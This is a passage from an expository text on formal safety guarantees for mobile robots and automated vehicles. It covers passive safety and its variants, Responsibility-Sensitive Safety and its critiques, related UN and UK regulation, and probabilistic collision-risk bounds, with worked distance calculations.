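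Fraichard's motto is to guarantee less rather than nothing. He recommends assuming very little about others and weakening the guarantee until the robot can keep it. His example is passive safety, which guarantees that the robot never drives into anyone, though someone may still walk into it or a lorry may hit it. In a later article, he contrasts this approach with the industry's habit of testing self-driving vehicles on real roads and patching the software when something goes wrong.

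In the safety game, passive safety changes only the definition of harm and leaves the opponent as free as before. The harmful states are now only those in which the robot touches something while moving, instead of all those in which it touches something. A robot that stands still can stay out of these states forever, so standing still is a winning state against any opponent. The remaining task is to ensure that the robot can always stop before it touches anything.

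### Looking only as far as the stop

Bouraine and her co-authors call a state a *braking inevitable collision state* if the robot will hit something before it has stopped, however it brakes. In the notation used earlier for inevitable collision states, the condition is

$$\forall u_b\ \ \exists t \in [0,t_b)\ \ \exists i:\quad A(u_b(s,t)) \cap B_i(t) \neq \emptyset .$$

Here $u_b$ ranges over the control sequences that stop the robot and keep it stopped, and $t_b$ is the time it takes to stop. A robot is passively safe as long as it stays out of these states. If the robot is already at rest, $t_b$ is zero and the formula includes no moment at which a collision would count, so a stationary robot is always passively safe, even if something is pressing against it.

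Neither the set of braking inevitable collision states nor the set of ordinary ones contains the other. A robot crossing in front of a lorry may be able to escape by driving on but not by braking. It is then in a braking inevitable collision state but not an ordinary one. A robot standing still in a trash compactor with no way out is in an ordinary inevitable collision state but not a braking one.

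Restricting the check to the braking time makes a conservative model usable, because the area people could reach in that time no longer covers the whole workspace. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² stops in two seconds. In that time, someone who moves at up to 1 m/s can move at most 2 metres, and where they go afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee. The look-ahead, which seemed to have no upper limit, now only has to cover the longest braking time among the manoeuvres the robot considers.

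### A robot that cannot see everything

People can also step out from places a robot can't see. At the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots*, L'Espérance, Kazemi and Gupta argued that these hidden areas alone make it impossible to guarantee that a robot will avoid all collisions in ordinary buildings, even where nothing can trap it. They suggested that this has implications for how architects design buildings that people and robots share.

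Bouraine and her co-authors treat hidden areas as cautiously as visible people. They assume that every point on the edge of what the robot can see might be a moving object that sets off in any direction at top speed. The area the robot can count on being free therefore shrinks from all sides as the forecast extends further ahead. They also prove that the software can ignore everything behind this edge, because anything coming out of a hidden area has to cross the edge first.

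Their simulations illustrate the sensor range this requires. The robot and the objects around it could move at up to 15 m/s, and the robot could brake at 7 m/s². From top speed, it needs 2.1 seconds and 16 metres to stop, and an unseen object could travel 32 metres in that time. The robot must therefore see about 48 metres of free space ahead, plus its own radius. The simulated sensor had a range of 80 metres.

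PassAvoid, a navigation scheme built on this idea, chooses a new control at fixed time steps. It samples possible controls, such as combinations of acceleration and steering, and computes where each would take the robot by the next step. It rejects a control if the robot could touch anything on the way or would end up in a state from which none of the braking manoeuvres it checks is safe. It can use any of the remaining controls.

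Most collision-avoidance software also tests a sample of controls, and if the sample misses the safe ones, the software has no safe control to choose. PassAvoid always adds to its sample the next piece of a braking manoeuvre it has already found safe. The proof that this is enough is by induction, as for safety filters, with braking as the fallback. A robot at rest can stay at rest. If a moving robot has a safe braking manoeuvre, it can carry out the first piece, and the rest is a safe braking manoeuvre for the next state. New observations cannot make the plan unsafe, because the conservative model already included everything the objects could do. The result holds however the objects move and whatever emerges from hidden areas, provided that nothing exceeds the assumed top speed and the robot works as it should.

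In one simulation, the researchers put the robot between a fixed object and another that was moving towards it, and let it travel only along the line between them, so it was in an inevitable collision state from the start. The robot slowed down, reversed, slowed again as it neared the fixed object and stopped beside it. The moving object hit the robot seven seconds into the run. In another simulation, a car-like robot drove among 22 objects that ignored it and one another. Over several runs, it was at rest in every collision, as passive safety requires. The researchers do not give the number of collisions, so the runs don't show whether the robot avoided many of them.

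PassAvoid can also lead the robot into avoidable collisions, since it plans only one step ahead and has no destination. A follow-up paper, *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, presents a planner that keeps the same guarantee but plans as much of the route as time allows.

### How much distance the promise takes

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out how far a robot must stay from obstacles to meet several guarantees of this kind. They proved the results with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot drives forwards along arcs. It may accelerate or choose a new arc only if it is far enough from every obstacle, and otherwise it brakes. The proofs cover every control program that respects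 these limits, however it picks a route.

The simplest guarantee is *static safety*, which means the robot never touches an obstacle, assuming obstacles never move. Ignoring reaction time, a robot with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $b$ only needs to keep its braking distance, $v^2/2b$, from obstacles. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't apply when a person is in the room, because people can move.

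For passive safety, the designers need to know the top speed $V$ of the obstacles. The obstacles may change speed and direction at any moment, and the proofs allow them to do so as often as they like between two decisions of the robot. While the robot is moving, its distance $d$ from each obstacle must satisfy

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\,\frac{v}{b} .$$

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is the furthest an obstacle can move towards it while it brakes. A robot travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. An obstacle with a top speed of 1 m/s can cover another 2 metres in that time, for a total of 4 metres.

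Once the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most $v+V$. The required distance, on the right-hand side of the condition, shrinks at exactly $v+V$, because $v$ falls by $b$ every second. The gap therefore stays larger than the required distance until the robot has stopped, whatever the obstacle does.

A real robot does not react instantly. Suppose it decides at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and can accelerate at up to $A$. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole interval and only then starts to brake. Its stopping distance $S$ and stopping time $T$ become

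$$S = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v\Big), \qquad T = \frac{v}{b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\varepsilon ,$$

and the robot may accelerate only if $d > S + VT$.

Suppose the same robot can accelerate at 1 m/s² and takes half a second to react. It could reach 2.5 m/s and cover 1.125 metres before it brakes. Braking then takes another 2.5 seconds and 3.125 metres. The obstacle can cover 3 metres in those three seconds, so the robot needs a gap of 7.25 metres instead of 4. With a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, which is closer to the values Mitsch and colleagues use, it needs only 4.30 metres.

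They also proved versions for imperfect hardware. If the robot may misjudge its position by 10 centimetres, it needs 10 centimetres more distance. Weaker braking adds far more distance. If a slippery floor might halve the braking power, the 4 metres needed in the case without reaction time become 8.

### The assumption that remains

Passive safety requires a correct limit on how fast others can move, but it doesn't require them to be careful, attentive or well-meaning. For people at close range, that limit can be hard to set. Zheng, Wieber and Aycard, in *Online optimal motion generation with guaranteed safety in shared workspace*, apply passive safety to a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person. At its full speed of 2 m/s, the arm can stop in about 0.15 seconds and 0.15 metres. In the same time, a boxer's hand can travel more than a metre. To be sure of stopping before any punch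 lands, the arm would have to keep more than 1.15 metres away, which would leave little of the workspace to share.

Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that people move their hands at reaching speed, which is at most about 1 m/s. A hand then travels no more than 15 centimetres while the robot arm stops, so 30 centimetres is enough. If someone moves faster, the arm may still be moving when they collide. Zheng and colleagues rely on the arm's light construction to keep the probability of serious injury low in that case (they cite 5% at 2 m/s).

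This seems a sensible compromise for a colleague who is busy with their own work. But it replaces a limit on what a person can do with a limit on what they usually do, and someone who wants the moving arm to hit them can exceed that limit. The guarantee covers hostile people only if the designers use the boxer's speed and accept the extra distance.

### If everyone keeps the promise

Bouraine and her co-authors give a second reason for passive safety, besides a robot's ability to guarantee it in difficult surroundings. If everything that moves is passively safe, there will be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one moving party and a passively safe party is always at rest when it is in a collision.

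The argument is valid, but its premises are demanding:

- Everything that moves must keep the promise, including pedestrians, cyclists and dogs.
- Each mover must have a correct upper limit on the speed of the others. A robot that allows for 1 m/s can fail when it meets a runner, however conscientiously it brakes.
- Each must start in a passively safe state, for which it is enough to start at rest.
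- Each must be able to stop and stay stopped, which rules out aeroplanes in flight and cyclists on ice.

The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that anyone gets anywhere, since it holds even if everyone stands still forever. Mitsch and colleagues treat arrival as a separate property and prove it only under further conditions. For example, their robot can get across an intersection if the vehicle on the other road never drops below a minimum speed and so cannot park in the middle. They note that without such a condition, an obstacle could block the robot's path and then block each new path it finds.

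The argument still partly holds when only some movers guarantee passive safety. Two movers that do will never drive into each other, and if one of them collides with a mover that doesn't, only the other will be moving. Each robot's guarantee holds whether or not others make the same one. Only the larger claim that collisions will disappear requires trusting others.

### Stopping in someone else's way

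The main objection to passive safety is that being at rest is not always harmless. Mitsch and colleagues write that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where others can no longer avoid it. Suppose the robot from the earlier example crosses a street where cars drive at 10 m/s. Without reaction time, passive safety requires it to be more than 22 metres from an approaching car when it begins to brake, 2 for its own stopping distance and 20 for the car's approach. If it brakes at just over that distance, it comes to rest two seconds later with the car's bumper almost touching it. The robot has satisfied passive safety, but a driver who has not yet braked cannot prevent the crash. If harm means any collision, the robot has helped to create a losing state.

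The reply is *passive friendly safety*, which Maček and colleagues proposed in 2009. It adds the guarantee that the other party had the time and room to avoid the collision. The designers now need two more facts about others, the weakest brakes $b_o$ they may have and the longest time $\tau$ they may take to react. The robot must then keep a distance of

$$d > S + VT + \frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V .$$

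The last two terms are the distance the other party needs to react and stop. If the driver in the example reacts within one second and the car brakes at 5 m/s², these terms add 20 metres, so the robot needs 42 metres instead of 22. It will then stop only where the driver can still avoid it, so the state is at worst pending. Mitsch and colleagues prove that every possible run of the robot is safe, but only that the other party has at least one possible run that ends in a stop without a collision.

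Fraichard says that passive friendly safety assumes that others can perceive and think and are not hostile, which he considers true in many situations. If a hostile driver sees the robot and aims at it, the guarantee still holds because the driver had the time and room to stop, but it protects nobody any better than plain passive safety. A sleeping driver or a toddler on a tricycle may not react within any time the designers allowed for, and then the guarantee is false. Passive friendly safety is therefore most useful among people who are briefly careless, such as those who turn a corner without looking but brake once they see the robot.

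A hostile person can also exploit a passively safe robot without ever touching it. Anyone who steps close enough makes it brake, and someone who chooses the moment well may be able to choose where it comes to rest, for instance on a level crossing. The robot can guarantee that it will stop but not that the place will be a good one. (Whether software agents can stop harmlessly is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

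Even with a friendly stop, a vehicle of this kind can promise not to harm by action but not that it will never harm by inaction, as Benenson, Fraichard and Parent (2008) concede in *Achievable Safety of Driverless Ground Vehicles*. A stationary robot may see a cyclist sliding towards it on ice and have room to roll back out of the way, yet it can stay where it is without breaking its guarantee. In the simulation with the two closing objects, the robot backed away only because the researchers had biased PassAvoid towards keeping it in motion. It would have been just as passively safe if it had stopped at once and waited for the impact. Whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it is an ethical question, but in practice people will expect a machine to get out of the way when it easily can.

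### Watching only the road ahead

Passive safety can also make a robot stop needlessly. If someone is walking close behind it, the robot has to brake, even though driving on would take it away from them. For such cases, Mitsch and colleagues introduce *passive orientation safety*, which makes the robot responsible only for the sector it can see. It must keep the usual distance from every obstacle in that sector. It must also be able to stop before its path leaves the sector, since something may be standing just out of sight. On a curve of radius $r$ with a field of view of angle $\gamma$, the visible part of the path has length $\gamma \lvert r\rvert$, which must exceed the stopping distance $S$. With a field of view of 90 degrees and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the robot in the example can take a bend at 2 m/s only if its radius exceeds 1.40 metres.

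The table compares the four promises for this robot. The robot can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and obstacles have a top speed of 1 m/s. For passive friendly safety, the obstacles can also brake at 1 m/s² and react within half a second.

| Promise | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Condition | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | $d > S$ | 2.20 m |
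| Passive safety | It touches nothing while moving | Top speed $V$ | $d > S + VT$ | 4.30 m |
| Passive friendly safety | As above, and others have room to stop | Also weakest brakes $b_o$ and longest reaction time $\tau$ | $d > S + VT + V^2/2b_o + \tau V$ | 5.30 m |
| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it touches nothing that was in view when it chose its path | Top speed $V$ | $d > S + VT$ for visible obstacles, and $\gamma \lvert r\rvert > S$ | 4.30 m, and 2.20 m of visible path |

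Passive orientation safety assumes no more about obstacles than passive safety does, but it guarantees less. A collision from behind while the robot is moving does not break the guarantee, because Mitsch and colleagues regard it as the other party's fault. The guarantee suits roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can see. It works less well in open spaces. Two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead can collide when their paths cross, even though both satisfy the guarantee. According to Mitsch and colleagues, collisions are again ruled out if every mover follows passive orientation safety and watches the full 180 degrees in front of it.

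Stronger safety guarantees also require robots to move more slowly. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds may go when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, as in a corridor, or 0.25 metres away, as in a doorway. Static safety allows 1.48 m/s in the corridor and 0.61 m/s in the doorway. Under passive safety, the limits fall to 0.77 and 0.12 m/s. With the values from the table, passive friendly safety allows only 0.12 m/s in the corridor. In the doorway, the robot may not move at all, because it needs 1.10 metres of clearance to start moving.

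These figures assume that everything near the robot might move. A robot that can tell door posts from people does not have to creep past the posts. Mitsch and colleagues prove a version in which each obstacle has its own top speed, zero for a wall. Much of the slowdown from passive safety therefore comes from what the robot does not know, and better perception can reduce that slowdown without weakening the guarantee.

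Even with better perception, a car cannot guarantee passive safety in motorway traffic. For a car that drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², among others with the same top speed, the passive safety formula requires 169 metres to every other vehicle, even without reaction time. Part of this distance comes from the model's assumption that an obstacle can reverse direction instantly. More realistic physics would shorten the gap required to the car ahead, but it would do little for the cars alongside, because a neighbour can swerve into the car's lane within a second or two and the car needs almost four seconds to stop. The car is therefore in a braking inevitable collision state whenever another vehicle is driving beside it. Motorway traffic works because drivers expect their neighbours to stay in their lanes, and any safety guarantee that holds there has to rely on that expectation too.

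## Guaranteeing never to be at fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses mathematically what drivers expect of one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They accept that a self-driving car will sometimes be in an accident, and aim to guarantee that it never causes one.

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that decides who must compensate whom for harm. The duty obliges people to take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others. What counts as reasonable changes with social norms and court decisions, so engineers cannot program it directly. RSS is one precise interpretation of the duty. It is meant to match how people understand the duty, let a car drive without blocking traffic, and allow engineers to prove that a car complies. The traffic requirement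 rules out some definitions that sound responsible. For example, a lane change could count as careful only if no other driver has to slow down for it, but a car that waited for such a gap would hold up everyone behind it.

The interpretation formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; do not take right of way unless others give it to you; be careful where you cannot see far; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

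Unlike passive safety, RSS still counts every collision as harm, but it assumes that the opponent in the safety game stays within certain limits. If others exceed those limits, a car that follows RSS may crash, and RSS then guarantees only that the crash is not the car's fault. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to a contract under which each driver may assume that the others follow the rules, and must follow them too so that the others can assume the same.

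### The distance to the car in front

The rule against hitting someone from behind requires a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the model allows for, until it stops. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

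During the response time, the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Braking from that speed takes another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$. The front car travels $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The gap therefore has to exceed

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

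Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car takes one second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking, 81.5 in all. The front car covers 25 metres if it brakes as hard as it can, so the safe distance is the difference, 56.5 metres.

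This calculation only needs to compare the cars' positions after both have stopped, because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap can only shrink until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo stresses that this step needs $b_{\min} < b_{\max}$. If a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² without delay and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the rear car would need to close the gap by 12.5 metres before the speeds match, so it would hit the front car if they started 6.25 metres apart.

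Suppose that the front car in the first example stops dead because it has run into a broken-down lorry (Hasuo's example is a comet). The follower now needs the full 81.5 metres to stop. If it was 56.5 metres behind and can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The follower has broken no rule, because under the model it could assume that the front car would never stop so abruptly. If it also had no room to swerve, it is not to blame under RSS.

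### Danger, response and fault

Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then correct. With a response time of one second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² (values chosen for illustration), two cars that were driving straight end up 25 centimetres closer together, so they need that much space plus a small margin. Passive safety would require 169 metres between them at motorway speed.

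A situation is *dangerous* if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The *proper response* depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake and the front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If it was the sideways distance, each car must stop moving towards the other. A driver is *responsible* for a collision if they did not make the proper response.

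In a reckless cut-in, one car moves sideways into the path of another that is driving straight ahead. The sideways distance between them is the last to become unsafe, so the car cutting in has to stop moving sideways, while the other car has no sideways movement to stop. If they collide, the car that cut in is at fault, even if the other car hit it from behind.

If everyone always responds properly, no two cars collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by the same induction they use for a single lane. Before two cars can touch, there must be a first moment when their situation becomes dangerous. Just before that moment, at least one of the two distances was still safe, so by the definition of a safe distance, the proper response can still prevent contact. The cars therefore either return to a safe situation or stop approaching each other, and the same argument applies the next time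 their situation becomes dangerous.

With many cars on the road, the proof also needs the responses to be compatible. A robot that checks obstacles one at a time can judge each one avoidable and still be trapped between them. RSS avoids this because each nearby car only adds a limit on acceleration, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. The RSS paper describes a plausible extra rule that would make the responses conflict. If a front car had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

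### Making up for the mistakes of others

The fifth rule requires a driver to carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre, if there is one, when another car has not responded properly. Without this rule, a driver who had responded properly could watch another car drift across the lane and let it hit them. The manoeuvre must prevent the collision, assuming the other car keeps moving as it does now, and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. It must also respect the proper response to everyone else, so that avoiding one accident does not cause another.

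The rule changes the verdict on the follower in the earlier example if the follower has better brakes. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it travels 21 metres while responding and 30.25 while braking, and stops about 5 metres short of the car that stopped dead. It has to brake that hard unless someone close behind makes doing so illegal. If it could legally brake that hard but brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² and crashes, it shares the fault.

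RSS therefore requires more than passive safety, which allows a stationary robot to stay put while a cyclist slides towards it. But a legal manoeuvre may not exist, as with the boxed-in car. The duty to evade also depends on a simple forecast of what the offender will do next, so an evasion that works against an inattentive driver may fail against one who follows the car as it swerves.

### Accidents that are nobody's fault

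Hidden road users make it harder to say who is responsible. Bouraine and colleagues had their robot treat every edge of its view as a possible object moving at top speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this for roads because a car could then never pull out past a building, since a distant hidden car could always be going fast enough to make it unsafe. They let drivers assume that hidden vehicles keep to reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. Drivers may also assume that hidden vehicles are not in a situation that only a breach of the rules could have produced.

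The second assumption leads to a strange case. A yellow car follows a red one at a safe distance, and a blue car is stopped further ahead, out of the yellow car's view. The red car swerves round the blue one at the last moment. The yellow car has no time to stop and no room to swerve, so it hits the blue car.

The yellow car isn't responsible, because it was allowed to assume that the red car was keeping its distance from anything ahead. The blue car isn't responsible either, because it was standing still. The red car broke the rules but hit neither of the other cars, and according to the paper it is unclear whether it can be blamed for their collision. The rules could have covered this case by requiring every driver to allow for a stationary car just ahead of the one in front. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², drivers would then have to keep at least 45 metres from the car in front, and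 people commonly drive closer than that.

The paper still proves that there are no collisions if everyone complies, even when road users cannot all see one another. The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. If a third hides them from each other, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by the induction hypothesis it responds properly to both. The other two can then rely on it and behave as if they saw each other. The proof considers only views blocked by other road users, although the paper's examples include buildings and fences. When those block the view, safety depends on the assumed speed limits.

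Under the model's assumptions, every accident therefore involves someone breaking the rules. But the culprit need not be one of those who collided, and a court needs to know who the culprit is to assign liability.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, raise a related doubt that doesn't depend on hidden cars. They rewrote the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a theorem prover. In their version, nobody who follows the policy is responsible for an accident, but this is trivially true because "responsible" means "failed to follow the policy". This property alone is worth little, since a policy that prevented no accidents could also have it. RSS also needs every accident to have at least one responsible party, which Roohi and colleagues leave as an open problem.

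The difficulty comes from delayed measurements. The original model gives drivers time to react but assumes that they always know one another's current speed and position. Real sensor readings arrive slightly late, so two cars can register the start of the danger at different times. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars using the original safe distances with delayed measurements will crash. In the worked example, a sensing delay of half a second on top of the response time would raise the safe distance from 56.5 to 73.4 metres. Engineers could count this delay as part of the response time, which looks sufficient for two cars in one lane, but Roohi and colleagues want a formal proof of any repair. They had reason to ask for one, because they had found several inconsistencies in the hand-written definitions. As they read them, the definitions would forbid a rear car that has stopped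 in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again.

Hasuo also points out that engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each type of traffic scenario, and that the number of scenarios is huge. He acknowledges that he argues only informally that a proper response satisfies the five principles, because the principles have no formal definition.

### Who sets the numbers

The safe distance depends heavily on the chosen parameter values. The table shows the worked example with different values, with both cars at 20 m/s.

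| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The follower responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m |
| The follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The response time of 0.3 seconds is one of the example values Hasuo cites. A car 40 metres behind another is in danger under the parameters in the first row and safe under those in the second. If it waits half a second to react and then crashes, whether it was at fault depends on the choice of parameters.

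Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for humans and machines and for dry and icy roads. This is sensible because a manufacturer that chose its own values could reduce its liability by assuming that other people brake gently. Hasuo sees unclear liability as a heavy burden on companies that want to deploy automated driving, so they would be strongly tempted to do this.

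Everyone also has to use the same values. If a follower keeps 57 metres behind because its rules assume the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but that car may lawfully brake at 10 m/s², the two can collide even though both obeyed their own rules. The proof that universal compliance prevents accidents assumes that everyone follows the same rules.

### The same line in law and standards

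Lawmakers also distinguish collisions a machine must prevent from those it may be unable to prevent. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways under limited conditions. Its test is whether a collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a British proposal of May 2026 to clarify the wording. The proposal combines this test with a requirement that the system pose no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users.

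The regulation uses driver models to decide which scenarios are preventable. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, the regulation provides two models for three types of motorway event, and the automated system must avoid an accident in the scenarios classed as preventable. Similarly, in RSS, the limits on other people's behaviour define what is foreseeable, and the response time and braking rate define what is preventable.

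European drafts also recognised that a driver can lose a safe distance through no fault of their own. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a rule under which a car must leave enough space to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and must readjust if someone cuts in or brakes and makes this temporarily impossible. The EU's type-approval rules on EUR-Lex prescribe parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities have to use. Hasuo reported in 2022 that people often advocated RSS in standards work, especially in the effort towards IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users.

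The newest rules are less specific. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. It takes effect in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start about a month after adoption. Such a regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A parallel text gives other countries, such as the United States and China, a template they don't have to follow.

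The regulation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to present a safety case, meaning a set of claims backed by arguments and evidence, which an authority reviews. The regulation does not prescribe fixed tests. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard. They may compare their system with a model driver, describe the behaviour they expect of the system, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any of these is better. A manufacturer could presumably build its case on RSS, but it would have to defend its own parameters, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for common values.

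Britain considered a standard much closer to theirs. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) says the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three options: an automated vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that it should be safer than human drivers in general. The department now proposes the competent and careful driver, and says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions at all. Some respondents found this standard too low for machines. Industry replied that nobody had defined a higher one that regulators could measure.

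### "The victims are hurt regardless"

Fault is a convention, and a person hit by a car is just as injured when the car was in the right. An example in the RSS paper illustrates this objection. A pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will keep waiting, and can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car has to brake. If they step out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible, though the pedestrian might be a child or someone who cannot see the light.

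Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that no car can guarantee the pedestrian's safety and still use the road. But they do not treat innocence as sufficient. They want a car to be cautious enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, and it has a duty to evade a collision even when the other party is plainly in the wrong. They can also point out that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the convention.

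This answer is good but incomplete, because the duty to evade begins only once the situation is dangerous, when it may be too late to stop. Whether a car slows down beforehand for a child who might run out depends on what the rules let it assume about pedestrians. Regulators could require more cautious assumptions outside a school and accept slower traffic there. Much of the objection then becomes a dispute about how to set these parameters, and the people most at risk have a claim to be heard in it.

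Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads are safer with them than without them. A fleet that was never at fault in a collision could meet the first requirement and still fail the second.

RSS offers much weaker protection against hostile drivers. Someone who wants a collision can cut in close ahead and brake as hard as possible. The RSS car will respond properly and evade if it legally can, but the attacker can choose a moment when it can't. The guarantee still holds in that case, because the car is not at fault for the collision.

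## Bounding the probability of harm

Worst-case safety, passive safety and freedom from fault always hold when their assumptions do. A planner that bounds risk guarantees only that harm is improbable, for example that the chance of a collision on its planned path is below one in a thousand. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues call such limits chance constraints in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, and describe them as the typical way to give planners a probabilistic guarantee.

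People already accept low but nonzero risks in most of what they do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and the probability that an aircraft's wing spontaneously detaches in mid-air at one in a billion. It would be strange to ban a delivery robot whose risk is lower than both just because nobody could prove it was zero.

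The other argument for bounding risk is that strict planners often stop moving in crowds. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot halts or makes needless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance falls well before the robot halts. It cites one study in which performance fell threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots stopped only at 0.55.

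Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated much denser crowds, with 11 to 21 pedestrians in an arena three metres square. They tested ORCA, a geometric method that looks for collision-free velocities and assumes that others will do their share to avoid collisions. ORCA had everyone's exact position and velocity, but the share of runs in which it reached the goal without a collision still fell from 95.2% with 11 pedestrians to 74.8% with 21, and it froze more often as the crowd grew. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, that share fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%, and the policy stood still less than 1% of the time.

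The learned policy has no guarantees, though. It reached the goal in more than 98% of runs at every density, but in the densest crowd it hit someone on the way in more than a tenth of runs. The experiment shows how much caution can restrict movement, but a planner that kept its risk low might also have frozen.

According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of everyone's path, because a planner that doesn't account for people making room will still choose a highly evasive manoeuvre.

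### Probabilistic collision states

Althoff and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a state is an inevitable collision state with a probability. Let $p_i(k,u)$ be the probability that the robot hits object $i$ during time interval $k$ if it follows the control sequence $u$. The value of a *probabilistic collision state* is then

$$\text{PCS}(s) = 1 - \max_u \prod_k \min_i \big(1-p_i(k,u)\big).$$

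For each interval, the formula takes the robot's chance of surviving the most dangerous object. It multiplies these chances over all intervals and uses the control sequence with the highest product. If the planner knows exactly how every object will move, the resulting collision probability is 1 in inevitable collision states and nowhere else.

The actual risk can be higher than this number. Suppose three people each have a 10% chance of blocking the robot's path in the same interval. The formula gives 10%, but if the three move independently, the risk is 27%. Althoff and colleagues therefore present the value as a lower bound. But the risk can also be lower than the value, because multiplying treats the intervals as independent. If one person has a 10% chance of standing in the way for two intervals in a row, the risk is 10%, while the formula gives 19%. The value is useful for comparing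 manoeuvres, but a manufacturer who wants to promise a low risk needs an upper bound. Adding up the probabilities for all objects and intervals would provide one, but it would make the robot more cautious.

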